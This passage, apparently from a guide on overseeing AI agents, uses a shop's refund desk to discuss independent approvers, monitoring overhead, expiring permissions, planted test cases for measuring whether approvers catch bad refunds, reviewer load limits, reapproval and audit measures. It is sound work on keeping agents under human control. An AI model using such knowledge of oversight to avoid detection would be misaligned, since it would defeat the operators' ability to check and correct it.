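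Independence also depends on incentives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee it. An approver whose bonus depends on fast refunds is therefore a poor choice. Using an outside approver adds delay, and the outsider may understand the system less well than the team does, as DORA warns about external approval in general. The shop can limit both problems by letting the team tighten controls immediately and sending the outsider only proposals to loosen them.

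Monitoring that agents can't reach also uses computing power. Constantin (2026) reports the overhead of one company's new system in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the refund desk spends 20 cents on computing for each of its 10,000 daily cases, a 20% overhead would add $400 a day.

Like an emergency change, every temporary permission needs an expiry time, along with a named owner, and the permission software should remove it automatically at that time. Under this rule, the store credit permission would have lasted until midnight. A permission can expire while someone still needs it, perhaps on the busiest day before Christmas, so a warning a few days earlier helps. Staff may also renew exceptions by habit, so the third renewal should be reviewed as a permanent change to the baseline.

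To find out whether approvers catch problems, the shop can plant harmful cases among real ones. Five each working day would give about 100 a month and add less than 1 percent to the approvers' load. If they stop 72 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 63 and 80 percent. Most of the work is in preparation. Writing 100 convincing cases takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. The payment software must discard every planted refund, whatever the approver decides, and the shop must also delete the agents' notes about the invented customers.

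The test set should include unusual but valid refunds, because otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Staff should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones, and managers should use the results to fix the process before they blame individuals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have enough time. If approvers stop 60 percent of bad refunds at their usual pace and 90 percent without time pressure, they need a shorter queue. If they stop 60 percent either way, they probably need better information or training. Planted cases can't measure how people would handle harms nobody has thought of.

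The same framework recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. Reviewing 600 refunds a day at three minutes each takes 30 hours, so two people on eight-hour shifts could not do it properly. The framework also suggests leaving a share of decisions entirely to humans so that they keep their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving reviewers between tasks, including versions of the same task without AI. Both measures use up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

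Finally, the shop should reapprove the whole system at fixed intervals, say every six months, as if it were new. Its owners would have to justify every permission, exception and link they want to keep. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successful deployments as precedent rather than proof, and asking people before approval to describe a plausible chain of decisions that could end in failure. For the refund desk, reapproval might take four people two days and cost a few hundred dollars in test runs.

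Re-approval can reveal a decline, but it can also hide one if each review makes the current system the new reference, because further losses are then tolerated from a lower starting point. The shop should keep the original 72 percent on record and show it at every review, even if someone with the proper authority accepts 65 percent. It can't rerun the original system once the provider has retired the model, but it can keep the planted cases and their results. Reusing some of these cases alongside new ones makes results comparable from year to year and makes approvers less likely to recognise the tests.

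### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor can judge whether oversight has weakened without understanding every prompt. An operator who manages changes properly should already have most of the following figures.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of planted harmful cases that people stop, now and under the first approved baseline | A fall beyond the agreed tolerance, or no recent figure |
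| Share of valid planted cases that people refuse | A rise that accompanies better detection of harmful cases |
| Review time and rate of disagreement with the agents | Reviews get faster while approvals stay the same, or complex cases take no longer than simple ones |
| Share of running agents and links that the monitors cover | Anything below 100 percent |
| Temporary permissions that are past their end date or renewed more than once | Any without a named owner |
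| All changes to approval points and monitors since the first baseline | The same person requested and approved a change, or could overrule whoever did |
| Date of the last full re-approval, and of the last drill in which a reviewer stopped the system | Either is more than six months ago |

The auditor should also pick a few finished cases and ask a reviewer to explain from the records what happened, which agent made the decision and where a person could have stepped in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers can do this. If the people who approve $900 refunds can't explain how the system reached last week's decisions, they are unlikely to be checking the ones they approve now.
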